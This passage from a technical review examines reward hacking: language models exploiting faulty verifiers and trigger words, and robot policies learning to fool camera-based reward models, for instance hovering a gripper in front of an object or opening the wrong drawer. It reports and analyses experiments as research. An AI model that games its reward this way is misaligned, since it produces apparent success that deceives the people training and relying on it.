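The effects of different errors don't simply add up, either. When the researchers combined the language rule with the trigger word "Certainly", rejecting right answers that met both conditions, Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped using the English word, and its learning was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely, though it hadn't under either error alone.

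### Verifiers whose errors nobody planted

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers used in practice to train models on mathematics. When rule-based checkers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. One rejected 45° because the answer key gave π/4. To recover such answers, the researchers had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected. Using a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no special training as a verifier raised the trained policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

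Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned that verifier on about 20,000 examples of correct judgments. Among right answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% instead of 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. Despite these gains, it did worse in training. To find out why, they had a much larger model, GPT-4o, score samples of the policy's answers during training. GPT-4o had agreed closely with human judges on a test set of 1,000 answers. For about 450 steps, its scores matched the fine-tuned verifier's. Then the verifier's scores jumped, GPT-4o's fell steeply, and the policy's accuracy collapsed.

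The same divergence appeared with two other sets of training questions. The scores below are benchmark percentages. For the two mathematics sets, they come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show the final collapse. The last column is for a fine-tuned verifier that another group built.

| Training questions | Scores diverged near step | Before training | Rules only | Rules and the fine-tuned verifier | Rules and the other group's verifier |
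|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 450 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 400 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct (general science) | 200 | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

The late divergence fits the idea that a policy can exploit a reward error only once it can produce outputs that trigger it. Planted near-misses were common from the start, and the arithmetic models were exploiting them fully by step 50. The weakness in the fine-tuned verifier affected training only after several hundred steps, and a run that stopped at step 400 on DeepscaleR would have looked healthy.

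The verifier without fine-tuning also accepted many deceptive answers when the researchers tested it directly, but the policy never exploited it in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaw, in which case a stronger one might. A verifier that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning first withstood both the direct tests and a training run. The average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run.

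Other studies reviewed by Gupta and Joshi report that training has driven model judges to accept empty or formulaic answers. But of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. In the one experiment with inherited shortcuts that the review describes, two Qwen models went on to exploit the reward, while a Llama model of similar size resisted. It is therefore uncertain how often such collapses occur in other model families.

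*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found a natural verifier with many false positives that training did not exploit further. It trained three small models on 250 short Python exercises, each with about three unit tests, and repeated the training with about 105 stricter tests per exercise. A false positive was a program that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. For the main model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the original tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward than the stricter ones. After training with the original tests, the model's pass rate on unseen exercises was only 0.2 points lower than after training with the stricter tests, and the results ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points.

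The false positives didn't spread either. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of the 400-step run and 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with the other two models also showed no growth. That result is solid for one of them, but a rise of about four percentage points would probably have gone undetected in the runs with the other, a Llama model.

An audit of all 2,821 false positives from the main model found that nearly half were real bugs, so they were not just an artefact of the stricter tests. In 12% to 14% of the groups where any program passed, every program that passed was a false positive, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that had failed the stricter tests. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Sampling 16 programs per exercise before training was enough to predict which exercises would produce the false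 positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for the main model.

The exponential tilt predicts a steady share for a yes-or-no reward, but it doesn't explain why the trigger words in the arithmetic experiments behaved so differently. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how many questions an error works on. A faulty program passes the tests for only one exercise, while "python" earned a reward on every question. They haven't tested this on full-sized language models, and judging by their own experiment, the share of such isolated errors should shrink rather than hold steady.

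The share of false positives may also have stayed flat because the main model learned little. Training raised its pass rate on unseen exercises by less than 3 points, compared with 65 points or more for clean training on the arithmetic task. The flat share is therefore weak evidence about whether longer or more effective training with the same tests would teach the model to exploit them.

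## What have policies learned from permissive rewards in robot manipulation?

A robot's learned reward usually works from camera images, so the errors a policy can exploit depend on what the camera shows and what the reward model infers from it. The published cases involve four kinds of false positive: a failure that looks like success from the camera's viewpoint, the right action on the wrong object, a task that is almost finished, and a success that happened only in a model's prediction. In some cases researchers trained a policy and compared its reward with its true success, while in others they showed only that a model scores failed attempts too highly.

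### A gripper in front of the object

In the best-known case, a human judged the robot's behavior. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the robot moved its gripper between the camera and the object, so that on screen it seemed to be holding the object.

The training method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A network learns a reward function that explains these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on that reward. The person then compares the pairs of clips for which the network's predictions are least certain. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time.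 The policy gathered about 70 hours of experience during that training, so the person never saw most of the behaviour that the learned reward scored.

The network fits its rewards to the formula

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Suppose people prefer an apparent grasp to an obvious miss 95% of the time, but cannot tell a real grasp from a fake one and choose between those at random. The best fit gives the real and the fake grasp the same reward, 2.9 above the miss. The network has reproduced the human judgements exactly, and the false positive was already in them.

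With a single camera, a gripper hovering in front of an object can easily appear to be grasping it, because every point on a straight line from the lens lands on the same spot in the image. If the object is 1 metre from the camera and the gripper hovers 20 centimetres in front of it, the gripper covers the object much as it would in a real grasp, and the main clue is that the gripper looks 25% larger. Hovering also requires no contact or grip, so a policy that starts with random movements will probably learn to hover before it learns to grasp.

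*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, also attributes the problem to the single viewpoint. OpenAI's researchers solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. Their account shows that a policy can learn this trick, but not how often, because it gives no success rates.

AI judges can also produce false positives. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on 40 manipulation tasks, most of them simulated. Each policy started with random movements, and its only reward was a model's running estimate of task progress. The robot received this reward throughout the episode, so a misleading pose kept being rewarded for as long as the robot held it.

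Policies reached a 50% success rate on seven tasks with rewards from GPT-5 and on five with rewards from Gemini 3 Pro, both general-purpose models released in 2025. They reached it on 24 tasks with rewards from SOLE-R1, a smaller model that Schroeder and colleagues had trained to provide rewards.

To explain the failures, Schroeder and colleagues compared two numbers for each final policy. *Perceived success* is the highest progress the reward model predicted during an episode, averaged over episodes. *True success* is the same average for the true reward. If both are low, the reward gave the policy too little guidance. If perceived success is high but true success is low, they call it reward hacking, which was the main way GPT-5 and Gemini failed as rewards. SOLE-R1's failures more often had low perceived success.

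High perceived success doesn't prove that training taught the policy to exploit the model's errors. The measure takes the highest score in each episode, so an error on a single frame could raise it even for an untrained policy. Comparing each final policy with the untrained one would distinguish between the two explanations.

Direct inspection gives better evidence about what went wrong. The researchers watched 100 rollouts and assigned each failure a main cause.

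| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell the object's state from an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit because the scene resembled success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

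The 2017 illusion belongs with the errors in the fourth row. The general-purpose models sometimes counted a blocked view of an object as a lift, or a nearby gripper as a grasp. The third and fourth rows both describe rewards that were too generous, and together they account for 60% of the failures with GPT-5 and 24% of those with SOLE-R1. These percentages are rough because the 100 rollouts average at most 25 per model.

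### The right action on the wrong object

A judge can reward the wrong task even when it has a clear view of the scene. Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, compared it with RoboReward by using each to train a real Franka robot arm. The arm ran π₀, a general-purpose robot policy that turns random noise into short bursts of movement. The learning algorithm left π₀ unchanged and trained a second network to choose the noise, so that network could select only from movements π₀ could already make.

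The instruction was to put a bowl on the table. The bowl started in a tall dish rack in a cluttered scene, and π₀ on its own succeeded in 20% of attempts. Each training run lasted 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes. An episode ended after 240 steps, or earlier if the reward model classified it as a success, which for RoboReward meant a grade of 5 out of 5.

The table also includes a second task on the same arm, putting corn in a pot. The verdict counts are for the bowl task.

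| | RoboReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| True positives during training | 6 | 18 |
| False positives during training | 45 | 0 |
| Success on the bowl task, before and after | 20% → 55% | 20% → 85% |
| Success on the corn task, before and after | 20% → 20% | 20% → 70% |

RoboReward's precision on the bowl task was 12%. It often gave the maximum score when the arm moved something other than the bowl. Each of these false positives also ended the episode, so the arm could not go back for the bowl.

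The reward also favoured speed. Each step earned −1 plus the model's score, which lay between 0 and 1, and the −1 disappeared only when the model accepted the attempt. Suppose the score stays around 0.5 until then. Moving an easy object by step 60 earns a total reward of about −30, while getting the bowl out of the rack by step 120 earns about −60. If the model accepts both, the arm earns more reward by moving the wrong object.

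Even so, the success rate rose from 20% to 55%. Under the exponential tilt, successes and accepted failures can increase together at first, which may be what happened here. The published verdict counts and success rates can't confirm this, because they don't show whether the trained policy moved the wrong object more often than π₀ had. The early endings alone might have held the policy back. Luo and colleagues did count wrong-object failures in the drawer task, and these rose along with success even when Robometer supplied the reward.

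The difference in final success rates is also inconclusive. Liang and colleagues tested each policy in 20 attempts, so 55% and 85% correspond to 11 and 17 successes. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 12.

### Almost finished

The corn task had two stages: putting the corn in the pot, then putting the lid on. The arm moved to the second stage when the reward model scored the first as complete. The starting policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this 5 out of 5. The fixed penalty was 2 points per step in the first stage and 1 in the second, so a near miss that was scored as a success also halved the arm's penalty per step. The arm then got another 200 steps, in which it practised with the lid while the pot was empty.

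After training with RoboReward, the arm often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack. Its success rate was still 20%, compared with 70% for the policy trained with Robometer, a gap too large to be due to chance.

The lack of improvement makes sense if near misses were common at the start. Suppose π₀ put the corn in the pot in 20% of attempts and dropped it nearby in 60%, and RoboReward scored both outcomes as successes. Since the tilt preserves the ratio between outcomes with equal scores, the success rate would reach only 25% even if training removed every other kind of failure.

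In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tracked reward and true success throughout training on two simulated tasks from LIBERO, a set of robot benchmarks. The tasks were closing a top drawer and closing a microwave. They trained policies from scratch with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns values and encourages varied actions, using five random seeds. Each run lasted 300,000 steps, with ten evaluation episodes every 5,000.

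The Dream2Reward paper compares two rewards for training policies on two manipulation tasks. One comes from Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model that estimates progress through a task. The other comes from the paper's own model, Dream2Reward, which compares each half-second of movement with the movement it predicts for a successful attempt. Policies trained with Dream2Reward learned to complete both tasks almost every time. Those trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither, even though Robo-Dopamine's reward increased at many checkpoints.

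Task difficulty doesn't explain the failure, because agents rewarded only for true success eventually solve the same two tasks almost every time. Liang and colleagues had chosen these tasks for an earlier experiment because of that high success rate.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the mismatch as a *late gap*. They rescale the model's reward to run from 0 to 1, then calculate

late gap = average reward − average success rate

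over the last quarter of the checkpoints. On the microwave task, the gap was 0.222 for Robo-Dopamine and 0.001 in size for Dream2Reward. They also took the 20% of checkpoints with the highest model reward and measured their true success. It was 0.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 100% with Dream2Reward.

The late gap is hard to interpret on its own. If late success was close to zero, a gap of 0.222 means the average reward was only about 0.22 out of 1. A policy that never moved would have the same gap if the model gave it a constant reward of 0.22. The success rate of the top checkpoints has a similar weakness, because it will be zero for any policy that never succeeds, regardless of the reward. The evidence that Robo-Dopamine rewarded the wrong behaviour therefore comes mainly from the checkpoints where reward rose but success did not.

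A flat reward may also have contributed. On a separate collection of robot videos, Robo-Dopamine's score barely changed in 58% of steps, which would give a policy little to learn from. Liang and colleagues note that Robo-Dopamine was designed to use a goal image and relies on several camera views. In the LIBERO runs, it received images from only one camera.

The rewarded states were probably near misses, although Zhang and colleagues describe them only as plausible-looking but wrong. The evidence is their recordings of real robots, in which many failed attempts got far into the task before the robot dropped something or stalled, and progress-based scores often stayed high afterwards.

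Schroeder and colleagues tested one possible cause of such errors. They retrained SOLE-R1 without real failed attempts, using expert demonstrations and copies with some sections reversed to imitate lost progress. The resulting model over-rewarded states that only looked close to success. Policies trained with it learned to hover near an object or line it up with its target, and more of their failures had high perceived success but low true success. This supports Tian, Wu and Bajcsy's explanation that over-rewarding comes from a shortage of failures in the training data.

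### A success that happened only in a prediction

A *world model* predicts what will happen if a robot takes a given sequence of actions. Some world models generate a video, and others also estimate the value of the outcome. A policy can use these predictions to practise without a robot. But if the model predicts success for actions that would fail on a real robot, even a perfect success detector will accept the attempt, because the generated video shows a success.

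In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They altered the actions partway through successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, opening the gripper too early or tilting the wrist. They ran each altered sequence in a simulator or on a real arm to see whether it failed.

Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts both future images and values, could hardly distinguish successful sequences from failed ones. On one group of LIBERO tasks, it gave a value above 0.5 to 79% of 484 failed sequences and about 70% of 1,196 successful ones. Used as a success detector with that threshold, it has a Youden's J of about −0.10. If a policy succeeded in 20% of attempts, only 18% of the attempts this detector accepted would be successes, which is slightly worse than accepting attempts at random.

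On another group of tasks, the model gave high values to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave them to only 0.3% of successes, so the low false-positive rate is not evidence of accuracy. The threshold of 0.5 may not suit these tasks, since the values are not calibrated probabilities of success. But the model's AUROC was 0.48, so no other threshold would have separated successes from failures well.

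Xu and colleagues also tested Ctrl-World, a video-generation model, on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere. They first adapted the model to the scene using only successful demonstrations. For 65 of 71 failed sequences, the predicted final images were closer to a recording of success than to a recording of the actual failure. In one example, the real gripper let go of the cup, but the predicted video showed the gripper still holding it.

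However, image similarity overstates the problem. Three people judged 15 of the predictions for failed sequences, and the majority saw a success in eight, whereas the similarity measure had counted 13 as successes.

Eight out of 15 is still enough to ruin a good detector. Let h be the share of failing sequences for which the video shows a success. For a detector with true-positive rate T and false-positive rate F on accurate videos, the overall false-positive rate is

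hT + (1 − h)F.

With h = 8/15, T = 0.90 and F = 0.05, this comes to 50%. The detector's own errors contribute only about 2 percentage points.

These experiments measured predictions and did not train a policy on them. Better predictions may not lead to better behaviour. After Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on verified failures, the models distinguished success from failure better on most tests. But when the researchers used predictions to choose among several candidate actions, they found no statistically established benefit.

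Liang and colleagues had more success with a similar approach. They used a different world model, DreamZero, to generate six possible futures at a time, ranked them with Robometer and had the arm follow the highest-ranked one. The task was to put an ice cream on a pink plate among plates of other colours. The arm succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 20% when it followed a single prediction, although there were only ten attempts. Choosing among six options gives a policy far less opportunity to exploit a world model's errors than thousands of training steps would.

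### Changed policies and mis-scored videos

The table sorts the cases by the mistake and by whether anyone measured the behaviour of a trained policy.

| What the judge got wrong | Case | Setting | Evidence about a trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Human judges, OpenAI | Simulation | Describes the learned behaviour but gives no rates |
| Viewpoint and closeness | GPT-5 and Gemini, Schroeder and colleagues | Mostly simulation | High perceived success and low true success after training |
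| Wrong object | RoboReward on the bowl task, Liang and colleagues | Real arm | Success rose to 55%, with 45 false positives during training |
| Near miss | RoboReward on the corn task, Liang and colleagues | Real arm | Success stayed at 20%, and the arm often dropped the corn outside the pot |
| Probably near misses | Robo-Dopamine on the microwave task, Zhang and colleagues | Simulation | Reward rose at many checkpoints without success |
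| Predicted outcome | Cosmos Policy and Ctrl-World, Xu and colleagues | Simulation and real arm | None, because the tests measured only predictions |

Reward models can perform very differently on recorded videos than in a training run. Liang and colleagues also tested reward models on 70 failed and 30 successful recordings of a real arm. Averaged over seven tasks, GPT-5-mini missed 80% of the failures, RoboReward 31% and Robometer 23%. Yet Robometer had no false positives while training the bowl policy. The two tests used different tasks and different rules for detecting failure, so their results don't conflict, but neither test could have replaced the other.

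The harm may also depend on whether the policy can collect new attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested Robo-Dopamine on 400 recorded attempts at four real-robot tasks, where its AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance. (Most of the successes were human demonstrations, so this partly reflects how the model scores human control and policy control.)

They then used rewards from Robo-Dopamine to improve a policy for the same tasks, training it only on recorded attempts. The resulting policy succeeded in 22.5% of 200 trials, compared with 17% for the original policy, which had learned by imitation. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the poor reward did no visible harm. This is probably because the policy could not try new ways of failing during training and learn which ones scored well.

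The evidence on individual reward models is less settled. The developers of a competing reward ran each of the comparisons with RoboReward, Robo-Dopamine, GPT-5 and Gemini. Results for Robometer differ sharply between studies. It raised success to 85% on the bowl task, but when Schroeder and colleagues used it as the sole reward, policies almost never succeeded outside one group of simulated tasks.

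The starting policies could explain much of this difference. Liang and colleagues started with a policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts. Schroeder and colleagues started with random movements, which rarely succeed, so any false positives would have made up a larger share of the early reward.

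## Can task success and a rewarded failure rise together?

Luo and colleagues counted how often a policy made the rewarded mistake before and after training, which none of the robot experiments described so far did. For comparison, they repeated the training with a reward computed from the drawer's true position. With Robometer's rewards, the arm learned to open both the correct drawer and the wrong drawer more often.

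### The drawer experiment

The arm ran a *diffusion policy*, which starts each short burst of movement as random noise and refines it in several steps with a network called a denoiser. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) describes how to train such a policy with rewards by treating each refinement step as a separate decision. Each step adds Gaussian noise, so its probability has a simple formula that a policy-gradient algorithm can use. Luo and colleagues trained all 251.7 million parameters of the denoiser this way, using PPO for 40 rounds of 126 rollouts.

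Robometer received eight frames from each rollout and the instruction "open the middle drawer". The success probability it estimated at the last frame was the reward for the whole rollout. In the control runs, the reward was *completion*, the distance the middle drawer was open at the end divided by the required 54 millimetres, capped at 1. A program labelled every outcome using the simulator's joint positions, which Robometer never received.

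All runs in the table below started from the same policy, which was trained on demonstrations without a learned reward. It opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of rollouts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points with 95% intervals, on 512 fixed test rollouts per policy.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
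| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

The recipe in the second row is the mix of progress estimates and a fixed penalty per step that Liang and colleagues used on the bowl task. RoboReward-8B is the 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward. All three learned rewards produced the same pattern, while completion raised success without a clear change in wrong-object failures.

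Three more runs each with Robometer and completion gave similar results. Wrong-object failures rose by 7.4 to 13.5 points across all eight Robometer runs, while the change across the eight completion runs was −0.4 to +4.1 points. The task, starting policy and optimiser were the same, which leaves the reward as the cause. Both sets of trained policies had also moved about the same distance from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, so the Robometer policies had not simply changed more.

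The success rate makes the Robometer policies look better than they were. A rollout counts as a success whenever the middle drawer opens far enough, even if the arm also pulls the upper one. About half of Robometer's 10-point gain over eight runs came from rollouts in which the arm opened both drawers. Such rollouts accounted for about a quarter of completion's 14.5-point gain.

The new wrong-object failures mostly replaced other failures. In five Robometer runs from a second starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared each test rollout before and after training. Of 2,560 pairs, 302 changed from some other failure to a success and 189 from some other failure to a wrong-object failure. Changes between success and wrong-object failure nearly cancelled out, with 45 in one direction and 50 in the other. These runs are a less clean test of what a learned reward does to a fresh policy, because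 the second starting policy had already been trained with both RoboReward-8B and Robometer. The overall changes were also smaller, at 8.4 points for success and 3.8 for wrong-object failures.

### Trials on a real arm

Luo and colleagues then built a full-size copy of the simulated drawers for a Franka Research 3 arm. They tested the first starting policy, three policies trained with Robometer and three trained with completion, all without further training on the robot. Each of 120 rounds tested the starting policy, one Robometer policy and one completion policy once each, in random order.

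| Policy | Successes in 120 trials | Wrong-object failures in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13 (10.8%) | 10 (8.3%) |
| Trained with Robometer | 21 (17.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Trained with completion | 24 (20.0%) | 12 (10.0%) |

The gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups, which the researchers chose as their main measure before the first trial, was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The evidence that success also rose is weaker, because an increase from 13 to 21 successes could be due to chance. But the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one, while the starting policy did not.

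These trials show that behaviour learned in simulation carries over to a real arm, but not what would happen if the training used real camera images. Robometer's scores suggest that the same problem would arise. On videos of the starting policy's trials, its average score was .59 for wrong-object failures, .34 for successes and .01 for other failures.

### How a good AUROC hid the fault

As noted earlier, Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's rollouts was .850 overall but only .539 against wrong-object failures. Someone who checked only the overall figure before training would have had little reason to worry. It is a weighted average over the different kinds of failure:

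AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures),

where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The 512 rollouts included 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so λ is 72/424, or .17. The formula then gives

(.850 − .17 × .539) / .83 = .914

for the other failures, which matches the value that Luo and colleagues measured directly. Even if Robometer had separated every success from every wrong-object failure, the overall AUROC would have risen only to about .93.

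The average also changes with the policy. After training with Robometer, wrong-object failures make up about 34% of failures. If Robometer separated each kind of failure from successes as well as before, its overall AUROC would fall to about .79.

Medical researchers call this problem *hidden stratification*. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes a model for finding abnormalities in X-rays that had an AUROC of .91 overall but .98 for abnormal images that showed implanted hardware, which is easy to spot. In the drawer task, the average also hides a group, and training makes that group more common.

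A reward can even rank wrong-object failures above successes and still look accurate overall. Across 20,992 rollouts collected from the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer's overall AUROC was .813. Its AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures was .372, so a wrong-object failure usually outscored a success. Of the 16 rollouts with the highest scores, 13 were wrong-object failures.

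The likely cause is the weak link between instruction and object described earlier. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, the average score of rollouts that had opened that drawer barely changed, from .619 to .602. Robometer's scores do depend on the type of task. Changing the instruction to "pick up the cup" brought the average below .02 for every outcome.

Robometer's failure to tell the drawers apart is surprising because Liang and colleagues had trained it to score a video as no progress when the paired instruction was for another task. They also found that it could match videos to instructions for unfamiliar tasks. But two tasks chosen at random usually differ in the action, the scene or both, so a model can tell them apart without learning what "middle" refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples of the same action on another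 object in the same scene.

### Why both outcomes grew

The exponential tilt predicts that an outcome will grow at first if its mean reward is above the average for the rollouts it competes with, which in the drawer task means all of them. Robometer gave successes a mean score of .64, wrong-object failures .61 and all rollouts .32. The two outcomes are .32 and .29 above the average, so both should grow at similar rates at first. RoboReward-8B also scored both outcomes above average, at .95 against .79.

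To test the size of the effect, Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's rollouts by exp(r/β). They chose β so that the mean reward rose by as much as it had in training, then compared the resulting outcome rates with the measured ones. The table gives changes in percentage points. The last row uses a success classifier they trained on simulator labels for this task.

| Starting policy and reward | Success, predicted | Success, measured | Wrong-object, predicted | Wrong-object, measured |
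|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Robometer | +9.7 | +10.0 | +7.2 | +10.2 |
| First, completion | +14.3 | +14.5 | −2.5 | +1.9 |
| Second, Robometer | +4.1 | +8.4 | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| Second, success classifier | +33.3 | +15.9 | −5.8 | −1.1 |

The tilt gets the direction of every clear change right, but it gets some of the sizes wrong by a factor of two. One reason is that training a whole network also creates new behaviour. β depends on a reward gain that is known only after training, so the comparison is not a forecast.

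The two increases are compatible as a matter of arithmetic, as Moya and colleagues show for language-model verifiers. Let p be the share of rollouts that end in either a success or a wrong-object failure, and q the share of those that are wrong-object failures. The success rate is p(1 − q), and its change from start to finish is

(1 − q at the start) × (rise in p) − (p at the end) × (rise in q).

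In the first five Robometer runs, p rose from 31.3% to 52.4% and q from 45.0% to 47.7%. The rise in p adds 11.6 points to the success rate and the rise in q removes 1.4, which leaves the measured gain of 10.2 points. Success falls only if the loss from q is larger than the gain from p. While a policy is still learning to open drawers at all, the gain from p can easily hide a growing share of wrong drawers.

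### Predictions made before training

The explanation for the drawer results came after the experiment, so it needed a test on new cases. Shapira and colleagues had tested the same condition on language models without training them. They took a set of questions that each contained a user's mistaken belief and, for each question, compared the average rewards for agreeing with the user and for correcting them. Agreement scored higher on 30% to 40% of the questions. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they generated more answers per question, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others.

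Luo and colleagues tested predictions about full training runs on a task in which the arm had to stack a bright red target cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube stood nearby, either blue or almost the same red as the target. Stacking the decoy without also stacking the target counted as a wrong-object failure. Half of the starting policy's 48 demonstrations stacked the target and half stacked the decoy. The policy had mostly learned to choose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked.

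Robometer's scores also depended mainly on position. These are its mean scores for the starting policy's stacks when the decoy was nearly red:

| Position of the stacked cube | Target | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| First | .55 | .52 |
| Second | .73 | .67 |

Because the policy chooses between positions, a decoy stack takes the place of a target stack. The prediction therefore depends on which of those two scores higher, and their scores relative to the average for all rollouts don't matter. Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on it:

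- With the target first and the near-red decoy second, the decoy scores .67 and the target .55, so wrong-object stacks should increase.
- With the two cubes swapped, the target scores .73 and the decoy .52, so wrong-object stacks should not increase.
- With the target first and a decoy that is sometimes near-red and sometimes blue, wrong-object stacks should again not increase. Blue stacks in the second position score only .17, which brings the average for decoys down to about .45, compared with .67 for the target. The policy makes the same choice of position for both colours, so the average decides.

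All three predictions held. In the first arrangement, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% of rollouts over three Robometer runs, while training on true success eliminated them. In the other two arrangements, Robometer training also eliminated them, and success rose to 88% and 84%.

The results depended on identifying which rollouts a failure competes with. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored .52 and the average for all rollouts was .34. The drawer rule, which compares a failure with all rollouts, would have predicted that decoy stacks would increase, but they disappeared. The researchers had evidence for their choice of comparison because they had seen how the starting policy responded when the cubes changed places. On a new task, someone would have to repeat that analysis and could get it wrong. The three arrangements also share one task, one starting policy and one reward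 model, so they are not fully independent tests.

Luo and colleagues tested each policy only in the arrangement it had trained on. When the target is always in the second position, a policy can succeed by always reaching there, so the high success rates don't show that the policies had learned to recognise the red cube. A reward with a position bias can produce a policy that does very well in the training arrangement but fails when the cubes are swapped.

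### Runs in which success fell

In separate experiments, Luo and colleagues left the denoiser unchanged and trained only a *selector*, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the denoiser at the start of each episode. The table shows the combined test results of five drawer runs for each reward.

| Selector | Successes in 224 rollouts | Wrong-object failures in 224 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
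| Before training | 43 | 41 |
| Trained with completion | 173 | 10 |
| Trained with Robometer | 15 | 187 |

The completion runs show that good noise sequences were available. With Robometer, success fell in all five runs while Robometer's average score roughly doubled. Two of the five drops in success could be due to chance.

Robometer usually ranked wrong-object failures above successes here, with an AUROC of .195. The selectors also optimised strongly, with an average KL divergence of 2.07 nats from an even choice, about the same as choosing evenly among three of the 24 sequences. At that strength, the tilt predicts that success will fall by 9.1 points and wrong-object failures will rise by 65.5. In the measurements, success fell by 12.5 points and wrong-object failures rose by 65.2. The fit is probably better than for the full network because a selector only reweights a fixed list of options,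 as the formula describes.

Robometer's published recipe would not have prevented this. On rollouts from these runs, its success test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. It also accepted the wrong-object failures about 60 steps earlier on average than the successes, which gives them a further advantage by reducing their total per-step penalty.

The full set of selector experiments covered both tasks and added a second reward, LIV, which scores how well the final image matches the instruction. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 runs. LIV's effect differed between the tasks. It didn't increase these failures in any of its six drawer runs, but in four stacking runs, tested with the blue decoy, it cut successes from 81 to 16 out of 256 and raised wrong-object stacks from 72 to 177.

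Across 26 combinations of run and decoy colour, the rank correlation between the tilt's predictions and the measured changes was .89 for wrong-object failures and .79 for success. As with the full network, these predictions used the reward gain measured after training.

All of this evidence comes from two simulated tasks, with one to eight full-network runs per reward. The robot trials covered only the drawer. Wrong-object failures were common from the start in both tasks, so the experiments provide little evidence about mistakes that a policy rarely makes at first. The full-network drawer runs stopped after 40 rounds, with both outcomes still rising in the runs from the second starting policy, so nobody knows whether success would eventually have fallen there as well.

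Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) followed training for longer in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model to answer medical questions, with a weak verifier checking each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models marked the same answers but had no influence on training. The panel's scores rose at first and then levelled off, while the verifier's kept rising. Among the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%. That share can grow just because real improvements run out, so it doesn't prove that the number of false credits increased. But on a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain while the reward kept rising, though it was still higher than before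 training.

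## Can a reward's error rates predict how the policy will fail?

Before training, an engineer can test a reward model only on attempts that a person or another policy has already made. These tests can expose a very poor reward model, but they are much less reliable for choosing between decent ones, and they rarely show which mistake a policy will learn.

### What the tests of robot rewards measure

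Few tests of robot reward models report a false-positive rate. Lee and colleagues compared 22 models on 2,831 episodes whose grades a person had checked. They report each model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its grade and the correct one on a scale from 1 to 5. RoboReward-8B had the smallest error, 0.665 grades. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots, had an error of 0.906.

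Two models with the same average error can have different false-positive rates. Suppose 100 failed attempts all deserve a 1. One model gives each of them a 2. Another grades 75 of them correctly and gives the other 25 a 5. Both models have an average error of 1 grade. If training counts only a 5 as a success, the first model's false-positive rate is 0% and the second's is 25%.

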